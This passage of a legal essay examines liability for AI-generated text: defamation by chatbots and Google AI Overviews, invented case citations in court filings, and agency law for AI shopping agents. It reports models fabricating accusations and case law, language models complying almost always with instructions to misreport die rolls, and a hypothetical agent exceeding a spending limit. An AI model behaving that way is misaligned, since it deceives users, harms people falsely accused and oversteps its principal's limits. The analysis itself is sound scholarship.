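AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, defended the outcome as sound policy because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. On this view, if a journalist prints a chatbot's false claim, the victim can sue the newspaper. That doesn't help a victim who loses business because a reader believed the claim but never published it. The law firm Haynes Boone lists questions that the unusual facts of Walters left open, including what happens when many people receive a false answer, when they believe it, or when the victim has told the company about it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects a similar claim to struggle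 in England, because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm and a single sceptical reader causes little. She also doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as people come to trust AI systems more.

### Readers who believed it

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it lost customers because of false AI-generated claims. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued it. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the model-written summaries that Google displays above ordinary search results.

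The company sued Google in March 2025 and put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million. No court has yet ruled on the substance of the claim. Google moved the case from state to federal court, but in January 2026 the federal judge Jeffrey Bryan held that it had done so too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026).

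In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has also sued Google. An AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender, and a First Nation in Nova Scotia read it and cancelled his December 2025 concert.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has addressed whether the text of an AI Overview is Google's own statement, a question the American cases have not yet settled. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood in the case ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual.

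On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, with the German word for "scam". Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026) records that the AI Overview began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid, and frequent changes of name. The official German text, LG München I (2026), reproduces the whole overview, which ended with advice to be extremely careful. A second search six days later produced similar accusations. Both overviews cited as their source a law firm's warning that concerned a different company and did not mention the publisher.

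The publisher and a subsidiary complained through their lawyers on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same accusations. Google asked for more information on 24 February. On 28 May the court banned Google from repeating most of the statements.

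German law distinguishes between someone who infringes another's rights directly and someone who only contributes to the infringement. Search engines normally count as contributors. Under a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, they have to act only when someone notifies them of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that the same rule should apply to AI Overviews because they were just another way to display what third parties had written.

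The judges disagreed, mainly because the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publisher with the dubious firm or mentioned its supposed changes of name. Another reason was that the overview confirmed the searcher's suspicion with a "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and recommended what to do. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so the judges treated the claims as Google's.

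The judges then explained why the lenient rule for search engines did not fit AI Overviews. The Federal Court of Justice had adopted that rule because the internet would be unusable without search engines, and because a search engine can't easily check the facts on pages that strangers wrote. The judges reasoned that people can search well without AI Overviews, and that Google has both the overview and the pages behind it, so it can compare the two without contacting anybody. They distinguished an earlier case about autocomplete, which suggests search terms, because an overview supplies an answer while autocomplete only helps someone phrase a question.

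Google also argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can follow the links to check. The judges accepted that users can check, but held that this doesn't free whoever made the statement from liability. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read the front page and never open the paper. The judges thought an AI Overview could likewise be understood on its own, and this one carried no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would have little point if users had to verify every link themselves. The Hamm judges made the same objection when Aesthetify argued that nobody should rely on the chatbot it had installed.

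A possible weakness is that the searcher had typed "scam". The Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible for falsehoods that a user's slanted question provokes. In Munich, however, Google's own autocomplete suggested the word to anyone who typed the shop's name, so Google could hardly blame the user for typing it.

The ruling also gives little guidance on an overview that faithfully summarises a false web page. The judges worried that if Google were not responsible, victims would have no one to sue, because no website had made the accusation. That concern doesn't apply when a website did make it. The judges also didn't look closely at how Google would check enormous numbers of overviews against their sources, and said only that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible.

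The decision is also preliminary. To get an interim injunction, the publishers only had to make their case credible, and a full trial could turn out differently. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google planned to appeal and that the order took effect immediately. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Google also has to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. The publishers pay the rest because the court refused some of their requests, including a ban on the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions in a dubious way.

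According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed a claim by surgeons against Google in September 2025 because it found that the AI Overview, read in full, was not false, though it accepted that Google could be liable for a false one.

The Munich court ruled against Google without considering whether it had been careless. German law doesn't require fault for an injunction, so the judges had to decide only who had made the statement. Walters sought damages under American law, and he would still have lost if Judge Cason had treated the reply as OpenAI's own statement.

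### Section 230 and who created the text

A version of the Munich question arises in American courts under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Someone who repeats a defamatory accusation is ordinarily liable for it, much like the person who first made it. Section 230 makes an exception online by barring courts from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A forum is therefore not liable for its users' posts, although the users are. In Levinson's terms, the statute protects relayers, who pass on a message that others have worded.

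Krista Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, sets out why this should not protect a company whose model writes the text. She represents the activist Robby Starbuck against Google, so she has a side. The core of the argument is this:

1. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided.
2. Under the statute's definition, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information is one of its providers.
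3. A company whose model generates a false accusation is at least partly responsible for creating it.

It follows that the accusation is not just someone else's information, and the protection does not apply.

The statute's wording settles the first premise. Courts have read its protection very broadly, applying it to terrorist recruitment material, false dating profiles and the algorithms that recommend such content, but in all of those cases a third party had made the content.

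The phrase "in part" in the next premise has to be read more narrowly than it sounds. A forum that supplies the text box and the formatting buttons has some part in every post, and if that were enough, Section 230 would protect nobody. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a federal appeals court held that a company loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. The website required people looking for a flatmate to choose from menus that disclosed characteristics such as their sex and sexual orientation, so it lost its protection for the resulting discriminatory content, but it kept its protection for what users typed into an open comments box. In a defamation case, what makes the text unlawful is normally the false accusation, so the company must have contributed to that.

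The third premise is therefore the crux. The best argument for the developers is that a language model only recombines what other people wrote. It learned its phrases from their text, and an AI Overview also draws on particular web pages, so the raw material always comes from "another" provider. Baughman quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's answer that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have met before. Nobody thinks this excuses a person who arranges them into a libel.

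Volokh's answer shows that recombination is no defence in itself, but whether the company contributed to the accusation still depends on what the model did with its material. Suppose one web page reports that the attorney general has sued several solar companies, and another lists Wolf River as a solar company. An overview that reads "Wolf River is facing a lawsuit from the attorney general" might take every word from those pages, yet neither page accuses Wolf River of anything. The third premise is strong in such a case, because the accusation exists only because the system joined the two pages. Wolf River alleges something very similar, that Google's overview cited sources that did not contain the overview's claim.

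The case against Google is much weaker if one of the source pages falsely reports that the attorney general has sued Wolf River and the overview repeats this in fresh words. Because the falsehood came from the page, Google might well keep its Section 230 protection under the test in *Roommates.com*. The accusation can also come from the user. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a news story about a neighbour's imaginary arrest has provided the defamatory part, although the model may add other details. Judges therefore can't settle the question for generative AI as a whole, and will have to compare the text with its sources and the user's request.

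Baughman also argues that immunity would leave victims with nobody to sue, since no human made the statement. The Munich judges had the same worry. This is a good reason for Congress to act, but weaker evidence of what Section 230 means, because the statute already leaves many people without a practical remedy, such as those defamed by users who can't be traced.

Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit, so that ruling didn't resolve whether the section covers AI output. Even if a court decides that Section 230 doesn't give a developer immunity, the claimant must still prove defamation under ordinary law, including fault.

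### Fault when no employee chose the words

A company knows or doubts things only through people. Under the rule that Adams applies, actual malice must be "brought home" to those in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. For a newspaper article, that usually means the reporter or an editor. When a model composes a sentence for one user in a few seconds, nobody at the developer knows the sentence exists. The engineers know that the model sometimes invents things, but that doesn't mean they know, or even suspect, that a particular claim about a particular man is false. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be wrong.

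Negligence is easier to apply to a developer because it depends on the care someone took, not on what they believed. A developer can be careless in testing its model, or in letting an AI Overview accuse a company and cite a page that doesn't mention it. But the claimant has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which Walters didn't try to do.

A complaint changes this, because somebody at the company then knows of a specific falsehood. If that person can prevent a repetition and does nothing, a court can examine an ordinary human decision. Starbuck's claims rest largely on this argument.

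Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely described him as a participant in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Haynes Boone notes that they settled that August. In October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI products had generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. These included claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that all of the statements are invented, and Google does not contend that any of them are true.

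Starbuck first complained in December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged the company and its chief executive. An employee contacted him that day, then wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into the newer Gemini. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the earliest of the 22 statements appeared two days after the second letter. Adams notes that Starbuck is not suing over Bard's statements, although Claims Journal described the lawsuit as being about Bard. Bard's statements matter only as evidence that Google had been warned.

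On 24 July 2026 Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case before either side had to produce evidence. At that stage a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's allegations as true and asks whether he could possibly win. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, had not shown actual malice and, under the law of Tennessee, where he lives, had not shown any damage. Adams found enough on each point because two people had approached Starbuck about accusations they had read, his letters might have reached those responsible, and he had described his fear that somebody would attack him or his family.

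Adams let through some very weak allegations. Starbuck relies on answers in which Google's AI "admitted" to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and to a deliberate bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google rightly objected that he was asking the court to disbelieve the AI about everything except this. A model generates an answer about its own design the same way it generates a false criminal record, and nothing suggests it could look up how many people had received a given claim. Adams kept the allegations because she could not draw inferences in Google's favour at this stage, and said the parties could examine them again once they had evidence.

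Google also relied on Cason's ruling and on its own warnings about accuracy. Adams replied that Cason had decided after seeing the evidence, whereas she did not yet know what Google's warnings had said or which users had seen them. She added that Delaware law doesn't require the reader to have believed the accusation, which removes part of Cason's reasoning. It is still undecided whether a disclaimer defeats a claim like Starbuck's. Whether AI output can defame anyone is also undecided, because Google assumed for its motion that it could.

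Even if Starbuck proves that he gave notice, he could still lose. His letters were not before the court, so nobody outside the case knows which statements they listed. Google could not learn from a letter about a false assault claim that its AI would later invent a shooting, and each of the 22 statements could be new in that sense. Adams thought the letters might have named all 22, but the first of those statements appeared only after the second letter, so Starbuck would have to show that Google's AI had been making the same claims earlier. The letters also went to lawyers, not engineers, but Adams was not convinced that this mattered, since building and managing such tools is a team effort.

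Another question is what Google should have done. A model has no stored article that its developer can withdraw, as a newspaper can. Aesthetify suppressed one German word, and a developer could similarly block answers that connect a named person with crime. That might also suppress true reports about other people of the same name, which a search company has reason to avoid. Still, a developer that had considered such measures and could explain why they failed would be in a far better position than one that did nothing about the letter. Courts have also treated a refusal to retract as possible evidence of actual malice. Notice doesn't help a victim who can't find anybody to notify, as happened at first when an AI agent attacked a maintainer of the software library matplotlib.

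### The four questions applied

In all these cases the developer's software delivered the words, and a model chose them. The developers had a larger share in the authorship than a firm like Aesthetify because they trained the model as well as writing its instructions. Google also selected the web pages its model drew on. Riehl contributed by asking again after ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read the document, and the search for "scam" helped produce a "Yes".

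It is harder to say whose position the words expressed. Riehl had asked for a summary of a legal complaint. If he had believed the answer, he would have concluded that the Second Amendment Foundation, rather than OpenAI, was accusing Walters of embezzlement. The foundation was the apparent principal, but it had never made the accusation, so ChatGPT had made up a position that nobody held and attributed it to a real organisation. The Munich overview, by contrast, appeared on Google's page under Google's name and answered the searcher's question directly, with no sign that anyone else was speaking. Most readers would take that as Google's answer.

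Google had to answer for the Munich overview by no longer repeating it, and Google was the principal, as the hypothesis predicts. The judges quoted a test very close to Goffman's question, whether a reasonable average user would see that a company had outwardly taken responsibility for the content. But they relied more on who had produced the words and on nobody else having made the accusation.

Cason ruled that OpenAI owed Walters nothing. Cason did not need to decide whose statement ChatGPT's output was, because the only person who read it knew it was false, Walters had no evidence of carelessness, and he had lost nothing. Starbuck's case against Google will probably depend on who opened his letters and what they did next.

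## The user who signs: AI-written court filings

It was hard to say whose position ChatGPT's false summary to Riehl expressed, partly because nobody had signed it. But a named person signs every court brief, and since 2023 judges have had to decide what that signature means when a model has written part of the brief and made up some of the court decisions it cites.

### What a signature certifies

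Lawyers in common-law courts support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. When a lawyer asks a language model for such decisions, the model can generate a plausible case name, court and year for a case that never existed.

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs filings in civil cases in US federal courts. It applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. When they present a paper to the court, by signing it or in some other way, they certify, among other things, that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The Supreme Court has added that a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has read the document.

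A model can write a brief's description of the law, but the person who signs the brief vouches that they have read it and looked into whether it is right. If the signer checked nothing, that assurance is false, whoever wrote the text.

The best-known early ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. According to Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, and their opponents questioned these, the lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his central point, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

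Courts that can't use Rule 11 hold lawyers responsible in other ways. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge publicly reprimanded a lawyer for an AI draft he had not verified, using the court's inherent authority to protect its own proceedings. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes the state's first appellate sanction for misusing generative AI, a $5,000 penalty. The court objected to relying on AI without proper oversight, not to using it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a state that changed its court rules this year to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Two months before *Mata*, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for bad-faith litigation over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT, although the court's main objection was that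 the rules did not allow the filing at all.

The Nebraska Supreme Court acted on invented citations in a lawyer's brief without needing to establish who or what had made them up. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that in *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December, the lawyer admitted that two decisions she had cited did not exist. She could not explain how they got there and denied using generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

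### Eight invented decisions in Wyoming

The *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, 2025) shows in detail how an AI-written filing comes about. Stephanie and Matthew Wadsworth were suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes in a case involving a fire. On 22 January 2025 their lawyers filed motions asking the judge to keep certain evidence from the jury. The motions cited nine decisions, eight of which did not exist.

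Rudwin Ayala drafted the motions and uploaded them to MX2.law, an AI tool that his firm, Morgan & Morgan, had apparently launched for its own staff. He asked it to add federal case law from Wyoming, then to "add more case law". He also asked for a new paragraph arguing that the jury should not hear that a discarded cigarette had started the fire. He copied the results into the motions without checking them. He said he had never used AI this way before.

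Two other lawyers' electronic signatures appeared beside his. T. Michael Morgan, his supervisor, had suggested one point for the motions. Taly Goody, the local counsel, was admitted in Wyoming and had sponsored the other two so that they could appear there. Neither seems to have received a copy before the motions were filed.

The defendants' lawyers did the checking and raised the possibility of AI a week later. The Wadsworths' lawyers apparently discovered the mistake only on 6 February, when Judge Kelly Rankin ordered them to explain why he should not punish them. They withdrew the motions the next day, admitted what had happened and paid the other side's costs of responding. Rankin praised their candour but removed Ayala from the case, fined him $3,000, and fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each.

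### Why the toolmaker paid nothing

Rule 11 allows judges to sanction lawyers, law firms and parties to the case. It doesn't cover a company that sells a drafting tool, because the company doesn't file or certify anything. In the Wyoming case, a law firm, Morgan & Morgan, had apparently made the tool. Rankin could have penalised the firm, but only for its lawyers' conduct, and he chose not to. The firm had trained its staff not to use the software as Ayala did, and it later added a notice that users must verify the output.

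Rankin was generous to the firm. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances", and he didn't identify any. He also didn't ask whether the firm should have given its lawyers a tool that could return eight invented decisions, when software can check whether a decision exists. Other judges have been harder on firms. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a court in Cook County, Illinois, that ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 towards the other side's fees and the lawyer's firm to pay $49,500.

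The insurer Nippon Life has sued the developer instead. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon alleges that a woman named Dela Torre settled a disability claim with it, then used ChatGPT to try to undo the settlement. With ChatGPT's help, she allegedly filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and later a new lawsuit. Nippon argues that OpenAI practised law without a licence and should be liable for the cost.

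In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that Nippon should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that ChatGPT practised law, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI took enough care over a product that people foreseeably use to write motions.

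### How often it happens

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. He counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. His database therefore omits false citations that nobody caught. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by October.

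The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven weeks or so of the fourth. Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. His total was 1,455 in mid-May and has since grown by more than his quarterly figures would account for, so he has presumably been adding older cases too. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

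### Principal without being author

The tool generated the names of the eight decisions in the Wyoming motions, so Ayala was their principal but not their author. By signing, he presented the claim that these decisions supported the motion as his own considered view.

The Wadsworths were principals too, since the motions made requests on their behalf. The mistake also hurt them, because they lost the chance to make good arguments for excluding the evidence when the motions were withdrawn. But Rule 11 separates the client's request from the lawyer's account of the law, and it forbids judges to fine a represented client for a baseless legal argument.

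So the hypothesis that the principal answers for the words holds here, with a qualification. Ayala had to pay because he had not made a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who checks every citation properly and still misreads a difficult decision is also the principal of the mistake, but has not broken the rule.

Rankin compared the signature to one on a contract, which binds people who never read it. The comparison is a little misleading, because contract law holds signers to the words they signed. Here the eight decisions dropped out of the case, and Ayala was held responsible for falsely assuring the court that he had checked them.

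### Lawyers who never read the draft

Morgan and Goody had no beliefs about the eight decisions, because they had never seen them. They had adopted the motions only by letting their names appear underneath. Rankin did not establish whether they had given Ayala permission to sign for them, and he held that it made no difference, because a lawyer breaks the rule either by lending a signature to an unread document or by tolerating a colleague's known habit of adding it. The Supreme Court calls the signer's duty "nondelegable", so trusting an experienced colleague did not excuse their lapse.

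He also pointed out that a quick look would have raised suspicions. None of the invented citations had a page reference, and they gave only the year, whereas a citation copied from a legal database would have had the full date. A supervisor who had read the motions and asked a few questions might have presented what he called "a closer call".

Other judges have also sanctioned some people who never used the AI, while sparing others. Ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions* reports that Judge Robinson fined four lawyers between $1,000 and $5,000 each, although only one had used ChatGPT. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last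 minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) covers a ruling that a lawyer can't leave the checking to support staff.

### An agent that files without asking

An AI agent could take the lawyer out of the process. The Alabama State Bar (2026) gives the example of an agent that detects a new file, drafts a response, emails it to the client for review and enters the deadline in the calendar, all without further input from the lawyer.

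If the agent also filed the response in federal court, the result would depend on whether the lawyer had authorised the filing. Under the federal rules, a filing counts as signed by a lawyer when it goes through her electronic account, carries her name and has her authorisation. A lawyer who gives an agent her login and tells it to file when ready has probably authorised whatever it files. Rankin's reasoning about standing permission supports this. The lawyer would be in a worse position than Morgan, because he relied on a colleague who owed the court the same duty.

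If the user never authorised the filing, the paper may be unsigned, and Rule 11 requires the judge to strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly signs it. Courts can therefore disregard text that has no principal until someone adopts it. Mr Hobbs, the landlord who received the assistant's offer to share a repair bill, has no such procedure. The closest equivalent outside court is ratification, the agency-law rule that lets someone approve an act afterwards. The person running an agent may also never read what it publishes, as happened in the matplotlib incident.

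Professional bodies mostly focus on prevention. The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* bars lawyers from letting agents prepare and file pleadings without meaningful supervision and review. The Washington State Bar Association's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) explains that the Oregon opinion requires the lawyer to supervise the company providing the agent, and that the agent itself does not count as the lawyer's assistant.

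Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* objects that nobody has explained what a lawyer should verify when an agent makes dozens of intermediate decisions. Retracing them all would mean doing the work again. The objection is weak for invented citations, since the lawyer can look up every case cited in the final document. It is stronger for omissions, because reading the finished brief won't reveal that the agent found a ruling that hurt the client's case and left it out.

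### Putting one's name to a machine's postcard

A signature has significant legal consequences, so it matters what people mean when they put their names to AI text. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, run in 2022, with texts from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

In the first study, 30 people produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited a generated one, chose one from three generated versions and accepted one unchanged. They posted each on a website and filled in a blank author field. On a scale from "me" to "AI", they mostly rated the generated postcards as belonging to the AI. Yet for each type of generated postcard, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect. Fine-tuning the model on a participant's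 own writing made no detectable difference.

The second experiment replaced the blank field with a menu that included "AI" and "GPT-3". Of 96 people, 71 credited the AI. When Draxler and colleagues told the same people that a human called Sasha had written the text, 79 gave credit. They report this difference as highly significant, but their test statistic, 31.92, is impossible because those counts could produce at most 8. The difference is best treated as tentative.

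The second experiment partly replicated the first and showed how much the effect depends on the form people fill in. The experiments differed in other ways, so the menu may not account for the whole change, and nobody was relying on the postcards. Still, people readily put their names to text they don't regard as their own. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone has thought about the words, and that is a reason for a rule like Rule 11 to state explicitly what the signer is committing to.

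### Delegating the dishonest part

Ayala was careless, but a user can also hand over a task hoping the machine will cheat. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and received one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting all sixes paid the most. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave the job to a machine in one of three ways.

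| How participants reported their rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People were more likely to ask for cheating when they could ask less explicitly. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest, which is weaker for someone who has only turned a dial. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same among the half or so who did.

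They then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, as users of AI agents do, for human and machine agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines for more of it than humans. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and had a financial incentive to follow the instructions. But when told to cheat fully, many of them reported honestly instead, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time.

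The final study replicated this with a different task, in which participants declared earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax for the Red Cross. The machines again complied more often than the humans, though at a lower rate of about 60 per cent. This time people asked machines for slightly more cheating, telling them to declare an average of 82.9 per cent of the income, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

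Adding warnings to the models' instructions helped. The most effective was a flat, task-specific ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's message. These models are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. The results for the dial and the other interfaces don't depend on the model, since they concern what people asked for.

### Should the whole burden fall on the user?

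The case for holding lawyers responsible for the AI-written filings they sign is strong. They are trained and paid to check citations, and they can look up the decisions. The die-roll results strengthen the case, because if a vague request excused the person who made it, people would have a reason to keep their requests vague. Rule 11 removes that excuse by treating the failure to check as the violation.

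It is weaker for everyone else. Hicks notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They make the same certification as Ayala. The words "reasonable under the circumstances" allow a judge to expect less of them, but their opponents still have to spend money answering arguments based on decisions that don't exist.

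Penalties for users also haven't stopped the problem. Three years after *Mata*, courts were still issuing hundreds of these decisions a quarter. If Charlotin is right about why the number is now falling, developers and toolmakers caused much of the drop, though hardly any court has held them responsible for the invented citations.

The experiments also suggest that honesty depends partly on design choices users don't control. About 75 per cent of participants were honest when the task had them write out a rule, compared with about 15 per cent when it had them turn a dial. The people who turned the dial towards profit should answer for it. But a user who wants the machine to cheat won't add a ban on cheating to the instructions, so the ban has to come from the deployer or the developer, and holding only users responsible gives neither of them a reason to add it.

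## The user who delegates: purchases and agency law

A lawyer can read a brief before signing it, but someone who sends an AI agent shopping usually doesn't want to check its work. Suppose Owen tells an agent, "Book me a flight to Denver on Friday, under $500." The agent has access to his saved card and airline account. It buys a non-refundable ticket for $740 and reports success. Friday is four days away, so Owen can't use the US rule that lets passengers cancel within 24 hours without penalty, which covers only bookings made at least a week before departure.

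Owen says he never agreed to pay $740. The airline says it sold a ticket to a customer with a valid card. Courts have long dealt with similar disputes about people sent to buy things for someone else, and the rules they developed make up much of agency law.

### If a human assistant had bought the ticket

The standard American summary of these rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, published in 2006. It is not a statute, but judges often follow it. If Owen had given the same instruction to a human assistant, he would be the legal principal and the assistant his legal agent.

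The assistant has *actual authority* to buy the ticket if, at the time of purchase, they reasonably believe from Owen's words and conduct that he wants them to buy it. An assistant told to spend "under $500" normally couldn't reasonably believe that about a $740 ticket. The answer might change if every cheaper seat had gone and Owen had also said he couldn't miss his sister's wedding, although a careful assistant would call him first.

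Under *apparent authority*, the purchase binds Owen even if the assistant lacks actual authority, as long as the airline reasonably believes that the assistant may act for him and that belief comes from something he said or did. The assistant's own assurances are not enough. A limit Owen set privately on the assistant doesn't protect him if the airline had no way of knowing about it.

An Alabama appeals court decided a very similar dispute in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Martin lent his credit card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for "unauthorized use", which it defines as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. The court held that Martin had authorised the use by handing over the card, so the cap did not apply.

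*Ratification* is approval after the event. Owen ratifies the purchase if he says he accepts it, or if he knows the price and takes the flight anyway. He must know the important facts and accept the purchase as a whole, so he can't keep the ticket and pay only $500. If he knows about the purchase and says nothing until Friday, a court may treat his silence as acceptance.

*Employer's liability* makes an employer pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. As Chang (2026) explains in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on AI hiring tools, the Restatement counts a legal agent as an employee if the legal principal controls the manner and means of the work, or has the right to, even if it seldom uses that right. The rule covers wrongs rather than contracts, so it doesn't affect the price of Owen's ticket. It would matter if the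 assistant sought a bereavement fare, like the one Moffatt wanted from Air Canada, by falsely telling the airline that Owen was flying to a funeral.

If apparent authority binds Owen to a purchase he had forbidden, he can recover his loss from the assistant who ignored the limit. If it doesn't bind him, the airline can claim against the assistant for implying an authority that didn't exist. Either way, the assistant pays, provided they have the money.

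### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Chang breaks the definition into four elements: the legal principal agrees that the legal agent should act, the legal agent acts on the legal principal's behalf, the legal principal has control, and the legal agent agrees or performs the service. Software does not meet the last element by starting the task, because a comment in the Restatement says that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be legal principals or legal agents. Under the same comment, a program's malfunction has the same legal consequences as a malfunction in any other instrument, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it.

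An AI agent, unlike a human one, can't be made to pay for the loss, because it has no money and owes Owen no duty that a court could enforce. The loss has to fall on Owen, the airline or a company behind the software.

### Treating the software as Owen's tool

One way around the obstacle is to follow the Restatement and treat the AI agent as a tool. On this view, Owen bought the ticket himself, much as if he had pressed the wrong button on the airline's website. His $500 limit was part of his own plans, not a limit on anyone's authority, and the purchase binds him unless ordinary contract law offers a way out.

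Owen's most likely way out of the contract is the law of mistake. An American court can let one mistaken party cancel a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and made the deal materially worse for that party. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Courts refuse if the mistaken party had taken the risk of being wrong. Owen would probably lose, because $740 is a plausible price for a flight at short notice and the airline had no sign that he had a limit.

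This approach is simple and gives sellers certainty, but it ignores the limit Owen set, even though he gave the agent his card on the understanding that it would respect that limit.

### Applying agency rules by analogy

Alternatively, courts could accept that the program is not a legal agent but apply the tests of agency law as if it were. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects something like this. The firm thinks courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor, and will ask whether the person or company that deployed it authorised its conduct.

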